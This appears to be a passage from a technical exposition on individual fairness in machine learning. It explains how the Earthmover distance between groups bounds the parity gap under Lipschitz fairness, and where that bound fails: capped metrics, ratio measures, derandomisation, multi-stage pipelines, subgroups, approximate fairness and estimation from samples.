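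Without the triangle inequality, the worst-case bias can depend on people outside both groups. Removing applicant $b$, who belongs to neither $S$ nor $T$, raises the worst-case bias from 0.2 to 1 because the fairness condition no longer limits the difference between the chances of $a$ and $c$. With a true metric, outsiders don't affect the worst-case bias, because a lender can extend any fair chances for the members of $S$ and $T$ to an outsider $z$ by giving $z$ the smallest value of $p(x)+d(x,z)$ over those members, capped at 1.

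The theorem still holds when two different people are at distance 0, as applicants in the same credit band are. Mathematicians call a distance that allows this a pseudometric. Computer scientists use the same duality to compare randomised processes. *Bisimilarity Distances for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2018) gives the coupling form of the distance for pseudometrics, and *Expressivity of bisimulation pseudometrics over analytic state spaces* (2025) derives the equality between the two forms from symmetry and the triangle inequality, along with a technical condition that matters only for infinite populations.

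### Distances above 1

If Ann is the only member of $S$, Ben is the only member of $T$, and the metric puts them 5 apart, the Earthmover distance is 5. The worst-case bias is only 1, because two treatments can differ by at most 1. The lender reaches this bias by approving Ann and denying Ben.

Replacing $d$ with $\min(d,1)$ restores the equality between the worst-case bias and the Earthmover distance, where the Earthmover distance is now computed under $\min(d,1)$. The bias does not change, because total variation distance is at most 1 and the cap therefore leaves the Lipschitz condition the same. The theorem applies to the capped distance because it still obeys the triangle inequality. For any $x$, $y$ and $z$, if the capped distance from $x$ to $z$ or from $z$ to $y$ is 1, their sum is at least 1, and the capped distance from $x$ to $y$ cannot exceed that. Otherwise, the cap has changed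 neither distance in the sum, and the inequality follows from the one for $d$.

The cap has to apply to the distances between people, because capping only the final result at 1 can leave a large error. Suppose applicants are either weak or strong, and the two kinds are 5 apart. In $S$, 60% are weak, and in $T$, 50% are. The two approval rates can differ by at most 0.1, since the groups differ in only a tenth of their members. Without a cap on the distances, the Earthmover distance is $0.1\times5=0.5$, which looks plausible as a parity gap and is already below 1, so capping it changes nothing. Capping the distance between the two kinds at 1 gives the correct limit, $0.1\times1=0.1$.

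The cap can also change which coupling is best. Put half of $S$ at position 0 on a line and half at position 1, and put half of $T$ at 1 and half at 2. One coupling moves everyone one step to the right. Another leaves the people at position 1 in place and moves the rest two steps. Under the ordinary distance, both have an average distance of 1. Under the capped distance, the first still averages 1 but the second averages 0.5, which is the true worst-case bias. The formula for positions on a line, which confirmed the distance of 0.12 in the lending example, would give 1 here because it is valid only for the uncapped distance.

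The condition is also stricter than necessary. With a true metric, only distances between members of the two groups must be at most 1, because individuals outside both groups do not affect the bias.

### Measuring treatment by ratios

The theorem measures the difference between two treatments by total variation distance, which can permit large relative differences when an outcome is rare. Suppose an advertiser shows Ben a job advertisement with a chance of 1%, and Ann is at distance 0.1 from him. Total variation allows her chance to be as high as 11%. The stricter measure $D_\infty$, which is based on ratios, allows only about 1.1%. It also needs no cap on the metric, because a distance of 5 still limits the ratio, if only loosely.

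For $D_\infty$, Dwork and colleagues proved that the parity gap is at most the Earthmover distance, but they did not prove equality. The bound holds because total variation distance never exceeds $D_\infty$, so every classifier that is fair under $D_\infty$ is also fair under total variation. They left a tight characterisation of when fairness under $D_\infty$ implies parity as Open Question 3.1.

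The proof of equality fails at the step that subtracts the smallest approval chance from everyone's, because subtraction preserves differences but changes ratios. Chances of 0.50 and 0.45 have a ratio of about 1.11, but subtracting 0.45 from both leaves 0.05 and 0, whose ratio is infinite. In the dual program, a unit of earth that travels from $y$ to $x$ counts as $e^{d(x,y)}$ units when it arrives. The program also has a second flow that corresponds to the limits on denials, and Dwork and colleagues could not eliminate this flow.

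With only two people in the population, one in each group, the answer is easy to find. Let their chances of approval be $p$ and $q$, with $p\ge q$, and let $d$ be the distance between them. The limits on the ratios are $p\le e^{d}q$ for approvals and $1-q\le e^{d}(1-p)$ for denials. Rearranging them gives

$$p-q\le(1-e^{-d})\,p,\qquad p-q\le(1-e^{-d})(1-q)$$

Adding the two inequalities and solving for $p-q$ gives

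$$p-q\le\frac{1-e^{-d}}{1+e^{-d}}=\tanh\frac{d}{2}$$

The largest possible gap between the two approval chances is $\tanh(d/2)$, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Chances of $e^{d}/(e^{d}+1)$ and $1/(e^{d}+1)$ produce this gap, which is close to $d/2$ when $d$ is small and never reaches 1. At $d=0.1$, the chances are about 52.5% and 47.5%, so the gap is about 0.05, whereas the Earthmover distance is 0.1.

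The same limit holds for any pair in a larger population, so the coupling proof also gives a tighter bound for groups. Under $D_\infty$, the worst-case bias is at most the Earthmover distance computed with $\tanh(d/2)$ in place of $d$. Since $\tanh(d/2)$ is at most $d/2$, the bias is at most half the bound Dwork and colleagues stated.

Even this bound is not exact in general, because a third person can lower the maximum. Suppose $b$ is halfway between $a$ and $c$, at distance $d/2$ from each. The limit on denials gives $p(a)-p(b)\le(1-e^{-d/2})(1-p(b))$, and the limit on approvals gives $p(b)-p(c)\le(1-e^{-d/2})\,p(b)$. The sum of the two right-hand sides is $1-e^{-d/2}$, whatever $b$'s chance is. This is always less than $\tanh(d/2)$:

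| Distance between $a$ and $c$ | Largest gap with nobody else | Largest gap with $b$ halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.221 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.632 |

These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, and $b$ belongs to neither group. Under total variation, $b$ would make no difference. An exact formula for $D_\infty$ therefore cannot depend only on the distances between members of $S$ and $T$, so the Earthmover theorem has no direct analogue for $D_\infty$.

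In the lending example, the low and high bands are 0.6 apart, and the middle band is halfway between them. Under $D_\infty$, the high and low bands' chances can differ by at most $1-e^{-0.3}=0.26$, so the worst-case bias is $0.2\times0.26=0.052$. The bound with tanh is 0.058, and the original bound is 0.12.

Research on privacy has settled one special case. Under local differential privacy, people randomise their data before releasing it, so that any two people's chances of giving the same answer differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This is the Lipschitz condition for $D_\infty$ with every pair of people at the same distance $\varepsilon$. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, proved that the total variation distance between two groups' answers is then at most

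$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}=\tanh\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

times the total variation distance between the groups themselves. A mechanism with two answers reaches the limit. It gives one answer with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ to the kinds of people who are more common in $S$, and with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ to the rest. If all three credit bands were 0.6 apart, the worst-case bias would be $0.2\times\tanh(0.3)=0.058$, so the bound with tanh would be exact. Kairouz and colleagues did not present this as an answer to Open Question 3.1, but it is one when all distances are equal.

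*Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Nuradha, George and Hirche, 2026) loosens the privacy condition by letting each probability exceed its limit by up to $\delta$, and the factor becomes $(e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. It does not allow different distances for different pairs.

*Generalized bisimulation metrics* (Chatzikokolakis, Gebler and colleagues, 2014) gives a linear program, similar to the transport problem, that finds the largest possible ratio between two groups' rates for any metric. Ratios are easier to handle because the lender can scale down everyone's chance of approval without changing the ratio. When the chances are small enough, the limits on denials no longer matter. In the lending example, the approval rate of $T$ can be at most 1.13 times that of $S$. The largest ratio does not determine the largest difference, because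 scaling down the chances also shrinks the difference.

No published work appears to answer Open Question 3.1 for a general metric. A data owner can still compute the worst-case bias for a particular population, because the limits on the ratios are linear in the approval chances. But this computation doesn't give a formula that explains the result the way the Earthmover distance does for total variation.

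### Random draws and fixed cutoffs

If the lender in the example approves only the high band, it approves 40% of $T$ and 20% of $S$. This gap of 0.2 can exceed the theorem's bound of 0.12 because the rule violates the Lipschitz condition. The middle and high bands are 0.3 apart, but their approval chances differ by 1. Another fixed rule, approving only the middle band, also violates the condition but approves 30% of each group. The theorem doesn't limit the gap for rules that violate the condition.

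A rule without randomness satisfies the Lipschitz condition only if everyone it approves is at least 1 away from everyone it denies. If any two people in the population can be linked by a chain of people, each less than 1 away from the next, the only such rules approve everyone or deny everyone. Some critics object to the condition for this reason. Fleisher reports an argument by Johnson and Jordan (2018) that the legal maxim that like cases deserve like treatment, when expressed with a distance metric, rules out sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. A defender could set a large distance between people just below and just above the age limit, but the metric would then merely duplicate the rule it is supposed to test.

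Later processing is safe when a decision depends only on an outcome that the data owner has already drawn at random. Lenders often apply a cutoff to a computed probability instead, which is not safe. Take Ann and Ben again, with approval chances of 0.70 and 0.62. If the data owner draws "approve" or "deny" and the lender sees only the result, nothing the lender does with it can make their chances of any decision differ by more than 0.08. If the lender instead sees the two probabilities and approves everyone above 0.65, Ann is certain to be approved and Ben is certain to be denied.

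When the lender receives the scores themselves, each applicant's score is the outcome. Ann always gets 0.70 and Ben always gets 0.62, so the total variation distance between their treatments is 1 even before anyone applies a cutoff. A scoring system that gives similar people close scores therefore does not satisfy the Lipschitz condition under total variation, and a cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into completely different treatment.

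How the data owner makes the random draw also matters. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) studies how to turn a randomised classifier into a fixed rule by making the random choice in advance. The simplest method draws a single threshold between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose chance is at least that high. Each person's chance of approval stays the same, and Ann and Ben get different decisions only if the threshold falls between 0.62 and 0.70, which has a probability of 0.08. If the data owner draws separately for each of them, the probability of different decisions is 0.45.

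Dwork and colleagues limit only the difference between two people's chances, so both methods satisfy their condition. Wu, Chen and Liu use a stricter standard, which limits how often similar people get different decisions. They show that an earlier method, which gives each person a separate pseudo-random threshold, can be almost as bad by this standard as tossing a coin for everyone. The single threshold preserves fairness perfectly only if there are infinitely many possible thresholds. Wu, Chen and Liu prove that if people's features vary continuously, any finite collection of fixed rules, apart from the trivial ones, leaves some unfairness between very similar people. With 100 rules, some nearly identical pair gets different decisions with a probability of at least about 0.01.

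With a shared threshold, the gap between groups in a single draw can be well above the theorem's bound. Take the worst-case chances in the lending example: 0, 0.3 and 0.6. With a threshold of up to 0.3, the lender approves the middle and high bands, and with one between 0.3 and 0.6, only the high band. In both cases the gap between the groups is 0.2. Above 0.6, the lender approves nobody and there is no gap. The average gap is $0.6\times0.2=0.12$, as the theorem allows, but the lender has a 60% chance of a gap of 0.2. With separate draws for thousands of applicants, the gap would almost certainly be close to 0.12. Wu, Chen and Liu also constructed a compromise based on a type of hashing that usually places similar people together. It keeps overall approval rates close to their expected values, but raises the limit on how often two people get different decisions from $d$ to at most about $1.5d$.

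### Selection in several stages

Many decisions have more than one stage. For example, a company may choose a team and later promote someone from that team. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that a process with two fair stages can be arbitrarily unfair as a whole.

Their simplest construction divides the population into fixed teams and picks one team at random. Everyone has the same chance of selection, so the first stage is fair. In the second stage, the company gives the top score to every member of one particular team and 0 to members of any other team. This stage treats all the people it compares alike, since they are always on the same team. But only members of the favoured team can get the top score.

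Suppose there are two teams, $S$ and $T$, and the metric puts everyone at distance 0 from everyone else. The Earthmover distance is 0, so an individually fair classifier must produce exact parity. But in the two-stage process, members of $S$ get the top score with probability 0.5 and members of $T$ never do. The rule about later processing does not apply, because the second stage uses the identity of the other people on the team as well as the outcome "selected".

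Real companies can produce the same pattern with good intentions. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan describe an employer who puts a mentor on every minority employee's team. If the company then promotes the best performer on each team, minority employees keep losing to their more experienced mentors, even though an audit of either stage alone would find nothing wrong.

The remedy is to give similar people similar chances of ending up on each kind of team. Two teams are of the same kind if the later scoring would treat the person about equally on both. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan prove that this makes the whole process individually fair up to a constant factor, so the group theorem applies to it with the bound multiplied by the same constant. For some broad families of scoring rules, the condition is also necessary for the process to be fair in this sense.

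A process that is fair overall can still treat the people who pass its first stage very unequally. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob are similar candidates with the same chance of getting a job offer, and each offer states the chance of promotion after a year. Suppose they are 0.1 apart and each has a 10% chance of an offer. If Alice's offer guarantees promotion and Bob's rules it out, their overall chances of promotion are 10% and 0%, which the Lipschitz condition allows. If everyone in $S$ resembles Alice and everyone in $T$ resembles Bob, the parity gap is 0.1 among all candidates but 1 among those hired. The bound has a clear meaning only once an auditor has decided whether the fairness requirement covers all candidates or only those hired.

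### The right distance and its scale

The fairness metric is easy to confuse with a distance between raw features, because later papers often describe individual fairness in terms of the data. For example, *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) defines it as giving similar labels to similar inputs. Its formula allows any metric on the inputs, including $d$, but the phrase "similar inputs" could lead readers to compare raw features.

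Raw features can make two groups look much closer than they are. Suppose a loan file has 50 fields, and the files of $S$ and $T$ differ only in the field for a recent bankruptcy, which everyone in $S$ has and nobody in $T$ has. The share of fields that differ puts the groups 0.02 apart. If the fairness metric puts an applicant with a recent bankruptcy 0.8 away from an otherwise identical applicant without one, the worst-case bias is 0.8. An auditor who used the raw features would bound the bias at 0.02, when it could be 40 times as large.

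Wu, Blume and Yeung give a formula that departs further from the Lipschitz condition. They compare each person's label with the average label of that person's nearest neighbours, found using only non-sensitive attributes, and then average the differences over the population. The engineers in $S$ and the financiers in $T$ are 0.05 apart under the metric. If field of study dominates the comparison of attributes, everyone's nearest neighbours work in the same field as they do. An employer who hires every financier and no engineer then gets a perfect score, even though the parity gap is 1 and the Lipschitz condition would limit it to 0.05.

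They also report a claim from the literature that using a common threshold for all groups achieves individual fairness, because people with the same score get the same decision. This is true only under a metric that puts people with equal scores at distance 0 and all others at distance 1. Under that metric, the Earthmover distance between the groups in the lending example is 0.2, which equals the gap when the lender approves only the high band. Calling a common threshold individually fair therefore means accepting a much weaker guarantee.

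The scale of the metric matters as much as its choice. Many papers allow a constant $L$ in the condition:

$$D_{tv}(\mu_x,\mu_y)\le L\,d(x,y)$$

The coupling proof then bounds the worst-case bias by $L$ times the Earthmover distance. To find its exact value, an auditor has to compute the Earthmover distance under $\min(L\,d,1)$. In the lending example, $L=0.5$ halves the worst-case bias to 0.06. Doubling the constant to $L=2$ gives a bound of 0.24, but the true maximum is 0.2 because the scaled distance between the low and high bands is 1.2, which the cap reduces to 1.

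A Lipschitz constant of $L=2$ with distance $d$ allows exactly the same classifiers as $L=1$ with distance $2d$. Knowing that two groups are 0.1 apart therefore doesn't bound the parity gap unless the constant is also known. With $L=1$ the gap is at most 0.1, but with $L=10$ the bound is 1, which every classifier satisfies.

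## Approximate fairness, other group criteria and subgroups

The coupling proof works for any two distributions of people, and for any quantity that cannot change faster than the metric allows. The bound therefore extends easily from whole groups to their qualified members or subgroups, and from approvals to scores. It is harder to extend to classifiers that satisfy the Lipschitz condition for most pairs of people but not all. A classifier can violate the condition for only three pairs in 100 million and still produce a gap of 0.1 between groups at distance 0.

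### Qualified applicants and error rates

Statistical parity does not depend on who would repay a loan. Equal opportunity, another common group criterion, requires two groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay.

Write $S^+$ and $T^+$ for the distributions of the qualified members of each group. The true positive rate of $S$ is the approval rate of $S^+$, so every individually fair classifier satisfies

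$$|\text{TPR}_S-\text{TPR}_T|\le d_{EM}(S^+,T^+)$$

If no distance exceeds 1, some individually fair classifier reaches this limit. The same argument, applied to unqualified applicants, bounds the gap in false positive rates, the shares of each group's unqualified applicants whom the lender approves. A lender with no gap in either rate satisfies a stricter criterion called equalized odds.

The qualified members of $S$ and $T$ can be much closer together than the whole groups. Suppose all qualified applicants are alike, all unqualified applicants are alike, and the two kinds are 0.5 apart. If the base rate is 30% in $S$ and 60% in $T$, the groups are $0.3\times0.5=0.15$ apart, and their approval rates can differ by up to that much. But the distance between $S^+$ and $T^+$ is 0, so the true positive rates must be equal.

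The qualified members of two groups can also be further apart than the groups themselves. Suppose half of each group is in a low credit band and half is in a high one, and the bands are 0.6 apart. The distance between the groups is then 0. In $S$, 30% of the low band and 90% of the high band would repay, while in $T$, 60% of each band would. The low band therefore holds 25% of the qualified members of $S$ and 50% of those of $T$, so $S^+$ and $T^+$ are $0.25\times0.6=0.15$ apart. A lender that approves nobody in the low band and 60% of the high band approves 30% of each group, but it approves 45% of the qualified members of $S$ and only 30% of those of $T$.

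The theorem does not cover precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, because the set of approved applicants depends on the classifier. In the last example, precision is 90% in $S$ and 60% in $T$. This gap of 0.3 is larger than the distance between the two groups' qualified members (0.15) or between their unqualified members (0.225).

To use these bounds, an auditor also has to know which applicants would repay, but lenders usually learn this only about those they approve.

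### Subgroups

The bound holds for every pair of groups, so it limits subset targeting, but only between subgroups that are close under the metric. In the example of the company that refuses to serve people with AIDS, if the metric for its service places them within 0.05 of other people with HIV, the two subgroups' refusal rates can differ by at most 0.05. If the metric places them at distance 1 from everyone else, the company may refuse all of them and nobody else.

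A small distance between whole groups does not imply a small distance between subgroups. Suppose $S$ and $T$ each consist of equal numbers of weak and strong applicants, and the distance between a weak and a strong applicant is 0.5. The distance between $S$ and $T$ is then 0. If half of each group are women, and the women in $S$ are all weak while the women in $T$ are all strong, the distance between the two groups of women is 0.5. A lender that approves weak applicants with probability 0.2 and strong ones with probability 0.7 approves 45% of each whole group, but 20% of the women in $S$ and 70% of the women in $T$.

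A weaker guarantee does hold. Any subgroup that makes up a share $s$ of $S$ has a counterpart in $T$, possibly made of fractions of people, at an Earthmover distance of at most $d_{EM}(S,T)/s$. The counterpart consists of the subgroup's partners under an optimal coupling. The distances between these partners, weighted by their share of the population, add up to at most $d_{EM}(S,T)$, and dividing by $s$ gives the average distance. In the example, the counterparts of the women in $S$ are the weak men in $T$, so the lender has to treat these two groups alike, but the guarantee does not compare the women in $S$ with the women in $T$.

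*Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between two groups on a subset of people with certain features, such as everyone over 60. The paper matches people across the groups so that a model's predictions for each pair are as close as possible. The bound is smaller if matched people also have similar features, and the paper uses this to choose better matchings when training models. But the bound also includes the total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions within the subset, which training cannot change. If the over-60s in one group have entirely different features from those in the other, this distance is 1 and the bound is useless.

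### Scores instead of decisions

Many lenders compute a score and decide later. Suppose a score $f$ satisfies $|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,d(x,y)$ for every pair of people. An optimal coupling $h$ of the groups also pairs up their scores, so it gives a coupling of the two score distributions, written $f(S)$ and $f(T)$. With the distance between two scores defined as their difference,

$$d_{EM}\bigl(f(S),f(T)\bigr)\le\sum_{x,y}h(x,y)\,|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,d_{EM}(S,T)$$

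This is stronger than a bound on the difference between average scores. If everyone in $S$ scores 0.5, while half of $T$ scores 0.4 and half 0.6, the averages are equal but the Earthmover distance between the distributions is 0.1.

For scores between 0 and 1, the distance between the distributions is the absolute gap in approval rates averaged over all cutoffs. The gap at a single cutoff can be far larger. If everyone in $S$ scores 0.64 and everyone in $T$ scores 0.66, a cutoff of 0.65 gives a gap of 1, although the distributions are only 0.02 apart.

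*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) shows that if the scores do not bunch together, so that their density never exceeds $C$, the gap at any cutoff is at most $2\sqrt{C\,L\,d_{EM}(S,T)}$. With a density of at most 2, $L=1$ and groups 0.02 apart, this bound is 0.4, so it allows a large gap at some cutoff even when the groups are very close.

A developer can also limit the distance between groups' score distributions without defining a metric on people. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) train predictors while keeping this distance below a chosen tolerance for every pair of groups. This gives approximate group fairness, but it does not ensure that similar people get similar scores.

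### Accuracy parity

Accuracy parity requires a predictor to be equally accurate for both groups. Zhao measures accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average of $|f(x)-y|$, where $y$ is the true value that the predictor tries to estimate. The predictor is deterministic and does not take group membership as an input. Zhao measures similarity by the Euclidean distance between people's features, and notes that the result extends to other metrics. If the predictor is individually fair with constant $L$, then

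$$|\text{error}_S-\text{error}_T|\le\sqrt{L^2+1}\;\,W_1(S_{XY},T_{XY})$$

Here $W_1$ is the Earthmover distance, and $S_{XY}$ and $T_{XY}$ are the groups' joint distributions of features and true values. The proof compares the errors for two people with features $x$ and $x'$ and true values $y$ and $y'$. These errors differ by at most

$$|f(x)-f(x')|+|y-y'|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|+|y-y'|\;\le\;\sqrt{L^2+1}\;\sqrt{\|x-x'\|^2+|y-y'|^2}$$

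The final square root is the distance between the two people when the true value is included as a feature. Averaging over an optimal coupling gives the result.

Zhao's summary calls $W_1$ the distance between the two groups, which makes it easy to overlook that $W_1$ also depends on the true values. In one of Zhao's examples, both groups have the same features, but the true value is always 0 in one group and always 1 in the other. A predictor that gives everyone 0 is perfectly fair to individuals. Its error is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, even though the distance between the groups' feature distributions is 0. The distance between the joint distributions of features and true values is 1, so the proposition holds.

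If the true value is whether someone repays, the bound is at least the difference in base rates, because every coupling pairs at least that share of people with partners whose true value differs. Individual fairness therefore implies accuracy parity only if the groups are similar in both features and outcomes.

Zhao also trained neural networks on law school data with a penalty on the distance between the networks' internal representations of the groups. The strongest penalty reduced the largest gap between the groups' cumulative score distributions from 0.296 to 0.048, and the already small accuracy gap from 0.011 to 0.006. Overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. Zhao did not report a measure of individual fairness.

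### Allowing a small share of violations

A sample can never prove that a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition for a whole population, because it may contain nobody from a small set of people whom the classifier treats badly. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, therefore allow some violations. They draw two people $x$ and $x'$ independently from the population, and call a classifier $(\alpha,\gamma)$-approximately metric-fair if

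$$\Pr\bigl[\,|p(x)-p(x')|>d(x,x')+\gamma\,\bigr]\le\alpha$$

where $p$ is the chance of approval. The slack $\gamma$ allows small violations for everyone, and $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that may violate the condition by more than that. With both at zero, the definition requires the Lipschitz condition for all pairs, except for a set that random draws never hit.

Rothblum and Yona prove that this relaxed condition carries over from a sample to the population. With high probability, every classifier in a given class that is $(\alpha,\gamma)$-fair on the sample is $(\alpha+\epsilon_\alpha,\gamma+\epsilon_\gamma)$-fair on the population. The required sample size grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon_\alpha^2\epsilon_\gamma^2)$ and with the class's ability to fit random noise. They split the sample into separate pairs so that the fairness violations are statistically independent. For linear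 and logistic predictors, they also give efficient learning algorithms whose accuracy is close to or better than that of the best perfectly fair predictor of the same type.

Requiring perfect fairness can make learning impossible in practice. Rothblum and Yona construct two kinds of metric. The first puts everyone at distance 1 from everyone else, so it imposes no restriction. The second puts each person at distance 0 from someone with the opposite true label, so a fair classifier must be wrong half the time. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. An efficient learner that must never violate the condition therefore has to guess almost at random under both, even though a simple, perfectly accurate and fair classifier exists under the first. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that these metrics are contrived.

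### A gap of 0.1 with almost no violations

To test whether the Earthmover bound still holds under this relaxation, suppose a lender has $k$ measures of each applicant, all between 0 and 1, and the distance between two applicants is their largest difference on any one measure. Groups $S$ and $T$ are equally large and uniformly distributed over all possible combinations of values, so the Earthmover distance between them is 0 and the theorem requires exact parity. The lender instead approves each applicant in $T$ with probability 0.5 and each applicant in $S$ with probability 0.6.

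Two applicants violate the Lipschitz condition only if they come from different groups and are less than 0.1 apart on every measure. Random draws come from different groups half the time. On one measure, two random values are within 0.1 of each other with probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$. The share of violating pairs is therefore $\tfrac12\times0.19^k$:

| Number of measures $k$ | Share of pairs that violate the condition | Parity gap |
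|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.012% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.000003% | 0.1 |

With ten measures, about 3 pairs in 100 million violate the condition. The classifier meets Rothblum and Yona's exact definition with $\gamma=0$ and $\alpha=3.1\times10^{-8}$, but the Earthmover bound fails. In the example, a member of $S$ and a member of $T$ with the same measures are at distance 0, which both the theorem and the definition permit. With 100 measures, the lender could raise the gap to 0.5 and still violate the condition for fewer than one pair in a trillion.

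Rothblum and Yona write that their condition protects every group much larger than $\alpha$, because on average its members are treated similarly to similar people outside it. In this example, $T$ is half the population, but each of its members has a lower chance than a member of $S$ with the same measures. The claim also requires that random draws produce similar pairs often enough. Their formal guarantee is weaker and remains correct. If $\alpha=0.01$, at most 10% of people can be in violation with more than 10% of the population.

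The slack $\gamma$ does little harm, because it adds at most $\gamma$ to the bound. The trouble comes from $\alpha$, which counts violations among random pairs, while the coupling proof needs the condition for the coupling's own pairs. If a share $\beta$ of the pairs in an optimal coupling violate the condition by more than $\gamma$, then

$$\mu_S(\text{approve})-\mu_T(\text{approve})\le d_{EM}(S,T)+\gamma+\beta$$

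because each violating pair adds at most 1 to the difference. In the cube, the optimal coupling pairs people with the same measures, and every one of these pairs violates the condition, so $\beta=1$.

The bound still holds in populations with only a few kinds of people. For the lender with three credit bands and equally large groups, two random applicants are a middle-band member of $S$ and a middle-band member of $T$ 4.5% of the time. Such pairs make up 30% of the optimal coupling, about 6.7 times their share of random pairs. The ratio is lower for the coupling's other pairs, so violations can be at most 6.7 times as common in the coupling as among random pairs. The parity gap is then at most $0.12+\gamma+6.7\alpha$, or about 0.19 if 1% of random pairs violate the condition and $\gamma=0$.

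An auditor should therefore check matched pairs as well as random ones. Kim, Kong and colleagues prove that, for any matching that includes everyone in both groups, the gap between the groups' average predictions is at most the average difference between matched partners. In the cube, an auditor who compared all of the roughly 500,000 pairs in a sample of 1,000 people would have a 98% chance of finding no violation, but comparing the two groups' average approval chances would reveal the gap.

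### Comparing averages over sets of pairs

Rothblum and Yona assume that the learner knows the metric. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, consider a learner who knows only some noisy distances, for example because a panel of experts has rated a sample of pairs. They define a comparison as a set $C$ of pairs of people. A predictor $f$ satisfies metric multifairness if, for every comparison in a chosen collection,

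$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim C}\,|f(x)-f(x')|\le\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim C}\,d(x,x')+\tau$$

Within each comparison, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance by at most $\tau$. If the collection contained every pair as its own comparison, this requirement would be the Lipschitz condition with slack $\tau$. A small sample is not enough to enforce so many separate conditions, so each comparison must make up at least a share $q$ of the pairs from which the panel samples.

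For linear predictors, they prove that the number of ratings needed grows roughly in proportion to $\log(N)/(q\tau^2)$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million only about doubles the number of ratings. This holds however complicated the metric is, even if it is too complicated to learn from the ratings.

The guarantee is strongest for comparisons with a small average distance. If that average is 0.02 and $\tau=0.03$, then for at least 75% of the pairs, the difference in treatment exceeds the distance by at most $0.05/0.25=0.2$. Comparing whole groups protects people much less. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum describe two populations whose credit differs on average, although each contains qualified people. A predictor could then treat unqualified members of one population better than qualified members of the other and still satisfy the condition.

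The cube shows the same weakness. With ten measures, random members of $S$ and $T$ are 0.73 apart on average, so comparing all pairs across the groups allows the lender's difference of 0.1. Comparing only very similar pairs would detect this difference, but random sampling would almost never produce such a pair.

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum let whoever commissions the ratings choose how to sample the pairs. If the pairs in one comparison follow an optimal coupling of $S$ and $T$, their average distance is $d_{EM}(S,T)$, so metric multifairness limits the gap between the groups' average predictions to $d_{EM}(S,T)+\tau$. This recovers the theorem's upper bound, up to the additive $\tau$. Finding an optimal coupling requires knowing the metric, but a rough matching would still give a valid, looser bound.

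### Estimating the distance from a sample

Dwork and colleagues assume that the data owner has data on everyone the classifier will treat, and can therefore compute the Earthmover distance exactly. An auditor with only a sample would naturally estimate it by computing the distance between the sampled members of $S$ and those of $T$. With many measures, this plug-in estimate can be badly wrong.

In the cube with ten measures, the true distance is again 0. A given person has at most a $0.2^{10}$ chance, about one in 10 million, of being within 0.1 of a random member of the other group. In a sample of 1,000 people per group, almost nobody has a close counterpart, so every coupling has to pair people who are far apart. The estimated Earthmover distance is at least the average distance to the nearest member of the other group, which is at least 0.22 for this sample size and still at least 0.11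 with a million people per group.

More generally, Weed and Bach (2017) show in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that the distance between a sample of $n$ people and a population spread over $k$ dimensions shrinks only at the rate $n^{-1/k}$ when $k$ is above 2. With ten measures, halving that distance therefore takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many people. According to *Statistical optimal transport* (2024), no other way of estimating the population from the sample has a better worst-case rate.

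Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, prove that estimating only the distance between two groups is not much easier than reconstructing both populations. When the data have many dimensions, the plug-in estimate converges at close to the best possible rate unless the groups have some special structure. A better rate is possible if the groups differ in only a few directions, but Niles-Weed and Rigollet conjecture that no fast algorithm can take full advantage of this.

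The plug-in estimate tends to be too high, which is the safer direction. By duality, it is the largest gap that any Lipschitz function produces between the two samples, and this gap partly reflects accidental differences between them. The estimate is therefore never too low on average, although it can fall below the true distance for a particular sample. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) reports the same upward bias for a related distance based on squared distances, and subtracts part of it. An auditor usually ends up with a bound that is too loose to be useful.

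The difficulty depends on the metric. If it uses only a credit score, the population lies on a line and the error shrinks at the much faster rate $n^{-1/2}$. The error in estimating the parity gap of one existing classifier also shrinks at this rate, however many measures there are. Sampling is a serious obstacle only for an auditor who wants to bound the gap of every individually fair classifier in advance under a metric with many dimensions.

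### Fairness as stability

Taturyan and colleagues treat individual and group fairness as versions of one property, which they call distributional stability. A predictor is fair if its predictions change little when the population changes in a specified way. The change is a limited shift in one person's features for individual fairness, and a change in the mix of groups for group fairness.

Suppose a share $\pi$ of applicants belongs to $T$ and the rest to $S$, and the lender approves 33% of $T$ and 21% of $S$. The overall approval rate is

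$$0.21+0.12\,\pi$$

As $\pi$ goes from 0 to 1, the rate rises from 21% to 33%. The slope of this rate is the parity gap, so the rate is the same for every mix of groups exactly when the classifier satisfies statistical parity. If the mix changes only among qualified applicants, the rate stays constant exactly when the classifier satisfies equal opportunity. Taturyan and colleagues extend the approach to equalized odds. In each case, the measure of unfairness is a Lipschitz constant.

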